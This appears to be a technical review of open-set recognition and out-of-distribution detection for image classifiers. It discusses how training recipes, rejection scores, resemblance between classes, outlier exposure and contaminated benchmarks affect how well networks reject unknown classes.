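Classifiers with similar accuracy can still differ in how well they reject unknown classes, depending on the loss used to train them. Vaze and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, to recognise bird species with either cross-entropy or ARPL. The two versions had accuracies of 86.2% and 85.9%, but on the easier unknown species, cross-entropy with MLS reached an AUROC of 88.3% and ARPL reached 83.5%. On car models, ARPL was ahead by about one point, so neither loss was consistently better.

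### The calibration argument

Vaze and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the link. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it correctly labels 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Cross-entropy is a "proper scoring rule", which means that with unlimited training data, the classifier with the lowest possible loss is perfectly calibrated. If networks that make fewer errors on test images are also closer to that ideal, they should be better calibrated. Their low confidence should then be a more reliable sign that something is wrong, including that the image shows a new class.

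The last step is weak because calibration describes only images from known classes. A vehicle classifier could be perfectly calibrated on automobiles, trucks, airplanes and ships and still give every bicycle a confidence of 99%, since neither the definition of calibration nor the training data rules this out.

Calibration also differs from the ability to separate two groups. If a classifier gives each of four equally common classes a probability of 25% for every image, it is right a quarter of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it also gives bicycles and trucks the same score, so its AUROC is 50%. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten greatly changes its calibration but doesn't change the order of the images by MLS. Calibration therefore can't explain why one network has a higher AUROC with MLS than another.

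Their other explanation, based on the length of feature vectors, doesn't have this problem. Cross-entropy loss is lower when correctly classified images have longer feature vectors, so a stronger network should push the features of known classes further from the origin while those of new classes stay near it. If this explanation is right, a training recipe that stops features from growing could hurt rejection even if it raises accuracy.

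### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, to separate the effect of training from that of architecture. It tested each network with 21 rejection scores on eight sets of images, ranging from object classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

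An ordinary ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.19%. Among networks up to that accuracy, accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation, a measure of how well two orderings agree, of 0.38. Among more accurate networks it was −0.08, and across all the networks it was 0.04. These coefficients pool results from rejection scores of very different quality, which weakens any correlation, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.95 of Vaze and colleagues, but the change at the ResNet-50's accuracy is still informative. Most of the networks below that accuracy had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, so even the positive correlation there depends heavily on one kind of training.

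A correlation of −0.08 is close to no relationship, but individual recipes made a large difference. The table shows AUROC averaged over all scores and test sets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 13.3% | 70.6% |
| Same procedure with unaltered images | 75.9% | 3.5% | 88.9% |
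| RandAugment | 77.7% | 3.3% | 88.8% |
| AugMix (blended distortions of one image) | 77.6% | 1.9% | 89.7% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 20.4% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 79.7% |
| SupCon (contrastive) | 77.4% | 6.5% | 79.0% |
| timm D | 80.0% | 3.0% | 83.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 41.3% | 74.3% |

The last two are modern training recipes from popular software libraries. The most accurate of the 56 networks was trained with TorchVision 2, but its AUROC was nearly 15 points lower than that of the network trained on unaltered images.

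The table can also be used to test the calibration argument. The timm D network was more accurate and slightly better calibrated than the one trained on unaltered images, but its AUROC was more than 5 points lower. Over all 56 networks, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17. This correlation came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks, and the other groups showed little or no correlation.

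### How mixed labels shrink the logits

CutMix is a variant of MixUp that pastes a patch of one image into another instead of blending the two, and mixes the labels to match. Suppose MixUp blends 60% of an automobile with 40% of a truck. With these labels, the loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the automobile logit exceeds the truck logit by 0.41, and it rises to 0.93 at a gap of 2 and 1.62 at a gap of 4. With an ordinary label, a wider gap in favour of the right class always lowers the loss, so training on blends removes much of the reward for long feature vectors and large logits.

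Krumpl and colleagues measured this effect in four of their networks. MixUp made the features shorter and less varied, and CutMix had a somewhat stronger effect. The length and variety collapsed with TorchVision 2, which combines both methods with label smoothing and other techniques. The largest logits also fell within a narrower range, and those of known and unknown images overlapped more. The overlap matters more than the range, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor would narrow the range without changing AUROC.

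The next table shows the share of unknown images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. ReAct clips unusually high values in the feature vector before computing a score.

| Training | MLS | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31% | 17% |
| MixUp | 58% | 40% |
| CutMix | 71% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 78% | 89% |

ReAct did better than the other method on the ordinary network but worse on the TorchVision 2 network. It relies on a pattern its developers described in ordinary networks, where images from known classes produce fairly even feature values and images from unknown classes produce lower but more variable ones. Krumpl and colleagues found that the newer training recipes change that pattern. Scores that use distances between features, or statistics from several layers, were less affected.

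Mixing labels doesn't always harm rejection. RegMixup, another of the 56 recipes, adds MixUp to ordinary training and still had an AUROC of 88.1%. Blended images also helped SphOR, which fixes the length of the feature vector and so never relied on it. Mixing also isn't the only cause of poor rejection, because SupCon had a low AUROC too. Label smoothing is harder to judge. TorchVision 2, the worst of the modern recipes, uses it, but so does the best TinyImageNet recipe of Vaze and colleagues, and neither comparison isolates its effect on a large network.

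### Do rejection scores only find mistakes?

A rejection score may partly detect images that are hard for the network to label, whether or not they belong to a new class. Krumpl and colleagues checked this by computing AUROC separately for known images that the network labelled correctly and for those it labelled wrongly. The three scores they highlighted include KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space, and GRAM, which compares patterns of features in many layers with those seen in training.

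| Comparison | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled known images against unknown ones | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Wrongly labelled known images against unknown ones | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Correctly labelled against wrongly labelled known images | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |

MSP is good at detecting the classifier's mistakes, so it often flags a misclassified truck as an unknown object. GRAM gives misclassified and correctly classified images the same scores on average, so it does not detect mistakes at all, but it separates both groups from unknown images equally well.

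This difference creates a direct link between accuracy and AUROC. If $a$ is closed-set accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the first two rows:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

At an accuracy of 76%, the formula gives MSP an AUROC of 85.2%. If accuracy rises to 86% and both groups' scores stay the same, the AUROC rises to 87.5%, because fewer known images are in the group that MSP handles badly. GRAM's AUROC does not increase. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues raised accuracy by 19.9 points and the AUROC of MLS by 13.4 points. If MLS had the same 23-point gap between the two groups there as MSP has here, the smaller share of images in the worse group would explain about 4.6 of the 13.4 points. The rest would have to come from better separation within the groups.

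However, the scores do more than detect the classifier's mistakes. On the ordinary ResNet-50, all 21 scores did clearly better than chance at separating even misclassified known images from unknown ones. Across the 56 networks, AUROC was about 10 points lower for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, and networks that did well on one group usually did well on the other. In networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, the gap between the groups nearly disappeared.

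Unlike AUROC, the area under OSCR counts only correctly labelled known images, so it equals $a$ times the first row of the table. At an accuracy of 76%, MSP gets 68.9% and GRAM 68.1%, although GRAM has the higher AUROC. Rejecting a truck that the system would have called an automobile does not lower the area under OSCR. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers may therefore prefer MSP, while one who wants to find new classes among the rejected images would do better with GRAM.

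Higher accuracy directly raises the area under OSCR, but not by enough for the TorchVision 2 network to match the network trained on unaltered images. If the TorchVision 2 network's scores are alike for correctly and wrongly labelled images, as they nearly are with MixUp and CutMix, its area is about 0.81 × 74%, or 60%. The network trained on unaltered images would get about 69% with a 10-point gap between the two groups.

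### When accuracy is a useful guide

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers varied different things. Vaze and colleagues compared ResNets of different sizes and improved a small network that started at 64% accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed and raised a network's accuracy above what ordinary training achieves. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a classifier rejects unknown classes when the classifier is undertrained or too small, training doesn't mix labels, and the rejection score depends on the classifier's confidence. It is a poor guide for choosing between training methods that all exceed the baseline accuracy. In 2024, Wang, Vaze and Han even reported a negative correlation between accuracy and rejection performance on large benchmarks.

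The score also has to suit the training recipe. When Krumpl and colleagues divided up the variation in AUROC, the type of unknown image accounted for 34% of it, the particular pairing of recipe and score for 21%, the recipe alone for 10% and the score alone for 7%. For networks with strong regularisation, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM. A designer who downloads a highly accurate network and adds a score developed on ordinary ResNets may get much worse results than those published for the score.

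An accurate classifier can also reject poorly when known and unknown classes look alike. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger present 3.1 million photographs of small objects, mostly food, falling through an industrial sorting machine. Their networks labelled 93% to 96% of known images correctly on four tasks, with calibration errors below 5%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, MSP still accepted 69% of images from other food classes, and GRAM accepted 36%. The task with 324 known foods had the lowest accuracy of the four, yet rejection generally improved as the number of known classes grew. Comparing accuracy across tasks is therefore a misleading way to judge rejection, even when the camera and the network stay the same.

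Changing only the amount of training data tests the rule more directly, since the network, the training recipe and the test images can all stay fixed. Krumpl and colleagues included such an experiment for a task with seven kinds of almond product, using a ResNet-18, three training runs per setting and all their rejection scores. They also compared a small network, ConvNeXt-P, with and without pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining raised MSP's AUROC on other foods from 73% to 88%. The photographs of those foods all came from the sorting machine and none were in ImageNet, so pretraining can help even when it doesn't include the test images, although ImageNet does contain some kinds of food. With GRAM, however, the share of non-food objects accepted rose from 22% to 40% with pretraining.

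A study of epileptic seizures covers the low end of the accuracy range. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model pretrained on brain recordings to recognise four types of seizure and treated four rarer types as unknown. They cite the link between accuracy and rejection as a reason to start from a strong pretrained model. The recordings came from 206 people, and no one appeared in both the training and test sets.

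Accuracy on the known types was only 55% to 74%. The best of seven rejection scores, which measures distance from the average features of each class, reached an AUROC of 66% on the rare types. The top scores differed from each other no more than results differed between training runs. When Bakhtiarvand and colleagues left one of the four common types out of training and treated it as unknown, the AUROC of all seven scores fell to between 54% and 58%, barely above chance.

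Labelling and rejection were both poor in this study, which fits the rule. Both may have the same cause, since brain recordings vary greatly from person to person, and features that don't carry over to new patients are of little use for either task. The test sets for the two rarest known types also came from only three to five people each. A better classifier would probably improve rejection here, but the study did not compare models of different accuracy, so it cannot show by how much.

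## Why are unknown classes that resemble known ones so hard to reject?

A classifier trained on automobiles, trucks, airplanes and ships will usually reject a bee, but it may well label a bus as a truck. The bus is a near-known unknown, an input from an unknown class that closely resembles a known class. Most standard tests use randomly chosen unknown classes, so they combine near-known unknowns and easier inputs in one average score.

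Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to measure how much resemblance matters. It sorts unknown classes by difficulty and covers ImageNet objects, birds, cars and aircraft.

### Grading the unknown classes

For ImageNet, the known classes are the usual 1,000, and the unknown ones come from a larger collection of about 11,000 categories. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges these categories in a tree, where "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them in the tree. Vaze and colleagues added up each unknown class's distances to all 1,000 known classes, then picked 1,000 hard classes with low totals and 1,000 easy ones with high totals. An unknown class that is close to one known class but far from the other 999 can therefore count as easy.

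The bird test avoids this problem by looking only at the most similar known species. Its pictures have labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. If $m_i$ lists how often each attribute appears in pictures of species $i$, the similarity of two species is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{m_i \cdot m_j}{\lVert m_i \rVert \, \lVert m_j \rVert}$$

The test has 100 known species and 100 unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues randomly chose the known species a million times and kept the choice that made the unknown species hardest to reject.

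Vaze and colleagues grade the difficulty of unknown car and aircraft classes by their names. A hard unknown car differs from a known one only in its model year, a medium one differs in its body type, and an easy one shares only the make. A hard unknown aircraft belongs to the same family as a known one, as the A330-200 and A330-300 do. A medium one shares only the manufacturer, and an easy one has a different manufacturer. Vaze and colleagues admit that car names are a rough guide to appearance. The table shows their 2021 AUROC figures, with medium classes counted as hard.

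| Test | MLS, easy | MLS, hard | ARPL, easy | ARPL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 72.8% | 79.3% | 74.0% |

On ImageNet, scores fell by 5 to 6 points when the unknown classes were hard instead of easy, but by only about 0.6 points when the number of randomly chosen unknown classes rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

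Newer figures are mixed. In a 2026 paper on evidence-guided rejection, Chen and colleagues tested common scores on features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, and trained only a final layer on the known classes. The best AUROC was 85.2% on birds, 65.3% on aircraft and 91.8% on hard ImageNet classes. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones because the bird and aircraft tests pool easy and hard classes, the ImageNet test has only 500 known classes, and DINOv2's pretraining data may have included pictures of the unknown classes. The aircraft result is still very low, probably because general-purpose features don't capture the small differences between variants. Vaze and colleagues, by contrast, trained the whole network on aircraft.

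Resemblance can also make it unclear what counts as unknown. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, then shown a poodle. The poodle is unknown if the labels mean breeds, but known if they mean dogs and cats. It is impossible to tell which is meant from two training classes, but much clearer with a hundred bird species that each label stands for a species.

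### Missing features and new ones

One explanation is the familiarity hypothesis, which says that networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Dietterich and Guyer. The vehicle network from the first example has features for wheels, boxy bodies and wings, but none that respond to a porcupine's quills. The porcupine's feature vector is short and its logits are low because it has none of the features the network detects.

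Existing measurements fit the hypothesis. Dhamija and colleagues noted in 2018 that unknown inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors than known ones, and Vaze and colleagues found that the vector's length alone works well as a rejection score.

It also explains why the classifier accepts the bus as a truck. Suppose a lorry has the features (3, 4, 0), for wheels, boxiness and wings. With the weights from the first example, its truck logit is 7 and its MSP is 98%. A bus has the same wheels and boxy body, so it gets the same three numbers. Its rows of passenger windows make no difference because no feature measures them. Every score computed from the feature vector, whether MSP, MLS or a distance, is therefore identical for the two vehicles, and no threshold can separate them. Limits on open space don't help either, because the bus's features lie among those of the trucks.

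Most unknown classes that resemble known ones lack some familiar features, but this may lower the top logit only slightly compared with the normal variation among known images. Suppose the top logit of known images follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold accepts 95% of these images. An unknown class that provides only part of the familiar evidence has a proportionally lower mean and the same spread.

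| Familiar evidence present | Mean top logit | Unknown images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 5 | 20% | 96% |
| 90% | 9 | 87% | 64% |

If the hypothesis is right, two other mistakes should be common. A truck half hidden behind a wall shows fewer familiar features, so the system may reject it. A photograph of a truck beside a kangaroo should be accepted as a truck, because the truck supplies all the evidence the network uses.

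### Ten thousand species

Lang and colleagues tested a much wider range of resemblance with iNat2021, which contains 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then graded every other species by its distance from the known ones in the family tree. An unknown species one step away shares a genus with a known one. A species four steps away is still a bird (or an insect), and one seven steps away is a plant or a fungus. They trained every network from scratch, so none had been exposed to the unknown species in pretraining.

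With MLS, AUROC for unknown species in a known genus was only 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap". Rejection generally became easier as the unknown species became more distantly related to the known ones, but plants and fungi were harder to reject than more closely related animals. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants are familiar to the classifier because they often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs. The familiarity hypothesis would predict this effect, but they didn't test the explanation separately.

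The best score also changed with distance. MLS did best up to six steps, but at seven steps, disagreement among five separately trained networks was a better signal. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar dependence with camera-trap animals. For unknown African species, PostMax had the highest AUROC (94.2%) when the known animals were also African. When the known animals were Swedish, its AUROC fell to 80.6%, and NNGuide did best with 97.8%.

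Lang and colleagues then tried to free networks from the trap. Features shared by a whole genus make a new member of that genus look familiar, so they trained the network to name the species while making its features useless for naming the genus, family or order:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{species}} - \lambda \sum_{t} \mathcal{L}_{t}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the classification loss at each broader level $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages the broader groupings. Training with this loss moved unknown species away from their closest known relatives in feature space. AUROC within a known genus rose from 68.0% to 69.9% for birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% for insects, but rejection of more distant species got worse. The opposite approach, training the network to name the broader groups as well, gave almost the same AUROC, 69.3% for birds and 76.6% for insects. This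 weakens the evidence that shared features make similar unknown species hard to reject.

As $\lambda$ increased, rejection of unknown classes that resemble known ones improved further while accuracy fell, but eventually rejection got worse too. This is another exception to the link between accuracy and rejection, which Krumpl and colleagues also found unreliable.

### Moths new to science

This problem arises in practice with insects, because more than 80% of insect species have not been scientifically described. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from photographs of moths in northeastern North America, western Europe and Central America. Each region has three kinds of unknown: moths recorded in or near the region, moths from Australia, and other insects and arachnids. Among the 38 methods tested, maximum softmax probability (MSP) and scores derived from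 it remained a strong baseline.

They also photographed 133 unknown species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The DNA of 59 of them differs so much from any in the reference database that they are probably new to science.

The benchmark includes auxiliary species for training, which are neither known classes nor among the unknowns in the test. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, use them to learn a separate boundary around each known species, instead of one "other" class for everything. Each known species $c$ has its ordinary logit $z_c$ and a second "exit" logit $e_c$, which together give a local probability of being unknown:

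$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{e_c}}{e^{z_c} + e^{e_c}}$$

Each auxiliary moth is used to train only the exits of the known species it most resembles. If a new moth gets a logit of 6 for its closest known species and 8 for that species' exit, a softmax over the two gives the exit a probability $\pi_c$ of 88%. The final score also uses the distance to auxiliary species and a check against the biological classification.

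| Method, Central America | Local moths | Australian moths | Non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD (no auxiliary species) | 92.7% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| Extended (one output per auxiliary species) | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| CUBE | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| CUBE with location | 96.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

These AUROC figures are far higher than those for birds in a known genus, but the local moths include more distant relatives, and the moth classifier is much more accurate (about 94%, against 67% for the bird classifier). Most of CUBE's gain over a classifier trained only on known species came from using auxiliary species at all. Just penalizing confidence on them raised AUROC on local moths from 92.9% to 94.9%, and the rest of the method added 0.9 points. Adding location helped most with Australian moths, whose coordinates alone make them implausible as Central American species. On the Panama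 photographs, adding location lowered AUROC from 96.1% to 95.7%.

The area under the precision-recall curve on the Panama photographs was only 38.8%, because new species are rare in that test. There are 197 photographs of them, while the Central American test set has 18,163 of known species. If a threshold wrongly rejects 5% of the known ones, an entomologist has to look through about 908 photographs of known species to find at most 197 of new ones.

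### When the classifier is confident

Unknown inputs that resemble known classes are most dangerous when the classifier is confident, because many systems send only doubtful cases to a person. In the evidence-guided rejection paper, Chen and colleagues therefore measured how often the system accepted unknown inputs with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of at least 90%. With MSP as the score and a threshold above 90%, a DINOv2 classifier accepted 16% of all unknown birds but 44% of these confident cases.

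Evidence from aircraft recognition suggests that a stronger network can make this worse. Replacing a ResNet-50 with DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of confident unknowns accepted from 48% to 87%. A network that is better at recognising trucks also recognises more of the features that buses share with them. But the comparison doesn't hold the number of rejected known aircraft constant, so part of the increase may come from a more lenient threshold.

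The EGUR-A method runs four checks on the class that the classifier proposes. Each check gives a strength between 0 and 1. The strengths below are invented values for a bus that the classifier has labelled a truck.

| Check | Strength |
|---|---|
| Is it as close to the training trucks as trucks normally are? | 0.6 |
| Is it much closer to trucks than to any other class? | 0.1 |
| Are most of its nearest neighbours trucks? | 0.5 |
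| Is it clearly closer to the average truck than to any other class average? | 0.3 |

The local risk is one minus the weakest strength, here 0.9, so a good result on one check cannot make up for a bad one on another. EGUR-A combines this with a residual risk, which measures how far the features lie outside the main directions in which known features vary. If the residual risk is 0.4, and the local and residual risks have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the system rejects the bus. Averaging the four strengths would have given a total of 0.54, and the system would have accepted the bus.

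The next table shows the share of confident unknowns that each method accepts when all methods reject the same share of known inputs. ViM is an existing score that also uses the residual.

| Test | Known inputs rejected | MSP | ViM | Residual risk alone | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 33.8% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, hard | 24% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 33.6% |

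EGUR-A accepts far fewer confident unknowns than MSP, but the four class-wise checks clearly help only on birds. On the other two tests, the residual risk alone does as well or slightly better. EGUR-A also rejects 70% of known aircraft, which few users could accept. When all unknown birds are counted, not just the confident ones, it accepted more than MSP did (11.6% versus 9.7%). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate an unknown class that fully overlaps a known one in feature space, as the bus does in the three-feature example.

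### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this kind of failure follows from the way most detectors work. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a new class, but a score such as MSP measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label, and a distance score measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the class is new. For example, the classifier is less certain about the pickup halfway between automobile and truck, which belongs to a known class, than about the bus, which does not.

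An unknown class can be hard to reject even if it doesn't look like a known one. In an example from Li and colleagues, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. They conclude that there is no simple fix, because a classifier trained only on known classes can't be expected to identify unknown ones. In their view, larger models, more data and training on outliers don't remove the mismatch between learning to separate known classes and having to detect unknown ones, and generative models have other fundamental limits.

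The argument is hard to dispute when known and unknown inputs produce the same features, since no score based on those features can tell them apart. It is less informative about how often this happens. Networks that learn to distinguish more classes need more features, and some of those will respond to what is new about an unknown class. Training on auxiliary moths improved the rejection of other new moths, so a detector can become more useful even if it solves a slightly different problem.

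## Do open-set and out-of-distribution benchmarks test the same thing?

Most of the tests described so far hold out some classes of a dataset during training and use them later as the unknown classes. Researchers in OOD detection usually train on a whole dataset and take the unknown images from another one. For example, they often train on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and take the unknown images from SVHN, which contains close crops of house numbers. The digits are new classes, but the images also look different from those in CIFAR-10, so a detector can do well by responding to either difference. When six CIFAR-10 classes are known and the other four are unknown, all the images come from the same dataset, so only the class is new.

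In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) looked for this difference inside a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images. They recorded the strongest activation after each of its four blocks of layers. Held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced similar activations to known classes in the early blocks and differed only in the later ones. Images of house numbers produced very different activations from known classes in the early blocks, which respond mostly to edges and textures, but more similar activations in the later blocks.

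Yang and colleagues, whose OpenOOD library contains tests from both fields, see the evaluation protocol as the only difference between open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. If they are right, methods should rank in about the same order on both kinds of test.

### Methods from both fields on each other's tests

Wang and colleagues trained networks using one of three methods: ordinary cross-entropy, ARPL+CS from open-set recognition, or outlier exposure from out-of-distribution detection. They combined each method with about ten rejection scores, then ran four standard open-set tests and six out-of-distribution tests with CIFAR-10 as the known classes.

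The eleven scores tested on the ordinary network ranked in mostly the same order on OOD and OSR benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their average results. The best scores overall were MLS and energy. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so it is close to MLS when one logit is well above the rest. For the car with logits of 7, 5, 2 and −6, MLS is 7 and energy is 7.13. Both scores keep the information about feature length that softmax removes, which is probably why they work in both fields.

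Two results don't fit the pattern. GODIN, which slightly alters each image before scoring it, had the highest average AUROC on the OOD tests (97.2%) but did worse than MSP on the OSR tests (86.2% against 88.9%). Training on MixUp's blended images lowered MLS's average on the OOD tests from 94.4% to 86.6% but left it at about 90% on the OSR tests. Closed-set accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, so someone who checked only accuracy and the OSR results would have missed the drop on the OOD tests.

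### Outlier exposure at two scales

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on its known classes together with a collection of other images. For those other images, the classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes.

On the small out-of-distribution tests, adding 300,000 random images as outliers during training raised the average AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 93.4% to 98.6%, which leaves little room for improvement. On the open-set recognition tests, the average rose from 88.9% to 93.2%, although the AUROC on TinyImageNet fell by about one percentage point.

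Wang and colleagues then built a larger test that separates semantic shift (new classes) from covariate shift (changed appearance). They used the Semantic Shift Benchmark for semantic shift. For covariate shift they used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other damage to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The detector is supposed to flag images from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, although OSR would require it to accept them. The table shows average AUROC with MLS.

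| Training | Small OOD tests | Small OSR tests | Large scale, new classes | Large scale, changed look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.4% | 90.3% | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| ARPL+CS | 95.1% | 92.3% | 82.1% | 73.4% |
| Outlier exposure, random images | 98.6% | 93.6% | – | – |
| Outlier exposure, photographs of places | – | – | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Outlier exposure, 15 million Flickr photographs | – | – | 71.1% | 73.1% |

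Outlier exposure, the best method on the small tests, was worse than ordinary training on the large ones. Its two reported averages for new classes seem slightly too low, since the individual scores in the paper average 81.0% and 74.2%, but both are still below the 84.1% for ordinary training. The photographs of places helped a little on ImageNet, raising AUROC on the easy classes from 80.3% to 82.4%. The losses were on the tests of birds, cars and aircraft, and it is hard to see how pictures of places could teach a network which bird species are new.

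Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how closely the outliers resemble the test images. For a sample of unknown images, they looked up the most similar images among the known classes and the outliers. These were outliers on the small tests but often came from the known classes on the large ones. AUROC also fell as the average distance between the unknown images and their nearest outliers grew. The 98.6% therefore partly reflects how well the random images happened to match the test.

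This evidence is only a correlation, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found something similar using outliers that shared no classes with the test images. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised AUROC on similar unknowns from 88.0% for MSP to 94.8%. With 200 ImageNet classes as known, it raised AUROC by only 1.5 points on similar unknowns and lowered it by 1.1 on dissimilar ones. The auxiliary moths that helped to reject other new moths also fit this explanation, because they were closely related to the test species.

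### New classes or new pictures?

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested whether detectors respond to new classes or to changed image statistics. They needed unknown images that resemble ImageNet's in everything but class, so they took them from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from. They removed any class that contains a known class or belongs to one, as "frozen dessert" contains "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because WordNet categorizes them inconsistently, and any class that people can't tell from a known one in a photograph, as with violas and violins. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

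The table gives average AUROC for four of the nine scores tested on 13 networks. OpenImage-O is an older set of unknown images from a different source. ASH computes its score after discarding most of the network's late activations. In the last column, the known images are sketches of ImageNet classes.

| Score | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
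|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| MLS | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |

On OpenImage-O, the three newer scores beat MSP by 3.3 to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, no score beat it by even one point. The last column is below chance for every score, so a sketch of a known class was usually rated less familiar than a photograph of a new class. ViM was much worse than MSP in that column.

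Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion. When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's confidence stayed at 98%. But ViM rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, and the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62%. The researchers also applied the scores to networks with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so every AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the scores tended to rate badly blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

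Newer scores may still help with new classes in other settings. All 13 networks were convolutional and had trained only on ImageNet, and the test contains no animals or plants. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, several scores that use the feature vector clearly beat MSP on NINCO, a different set of carefully checked images.

### Known objects among the unknown images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) introduced NINCO in *In or Out?*. They examined 400 random images from each of the popular sets of "unknown" images for ImageNet classifiers and found that many of the images contained known objects.

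| Test set | Images with a known object | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | a hayfield, although hay is a known class |
| Species | 57.0% | fungi, although mushroom is a known class |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% | – |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% | – |
| The 360 classes from the OpenMax test | 26.9% | organ pipes, although organ is a known class |
| Textures | 25.6% | "striped" pictures that show zebras |

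OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of iNaturalist plants (2.5%) had much less overlap. Some of the overlap comes from class names, as with hay. Other images happen to contain a known object, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky.

Test images that are labelled as unknown but contain known objects limit how well any detector can score. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of images with known objects and rejects everything else would still get an FPR95 of about 54% on Species, because 57% of the images contain a known object. Better networks can even look worse. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background and accepted the picture, which counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 classified it as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the picture, which counted as correct.

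When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from their Species sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the class means while allowing for how the features normally vary. Contamination had therefore hidden part of the Mahalanobis distance's lead over MSP. Contamination also affects the ImageNet results on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The easy half contains more known objects than the hard half, so the real difference in difficulty is probably larger than the 5 to 6 points that Vaze and colleagues measured.

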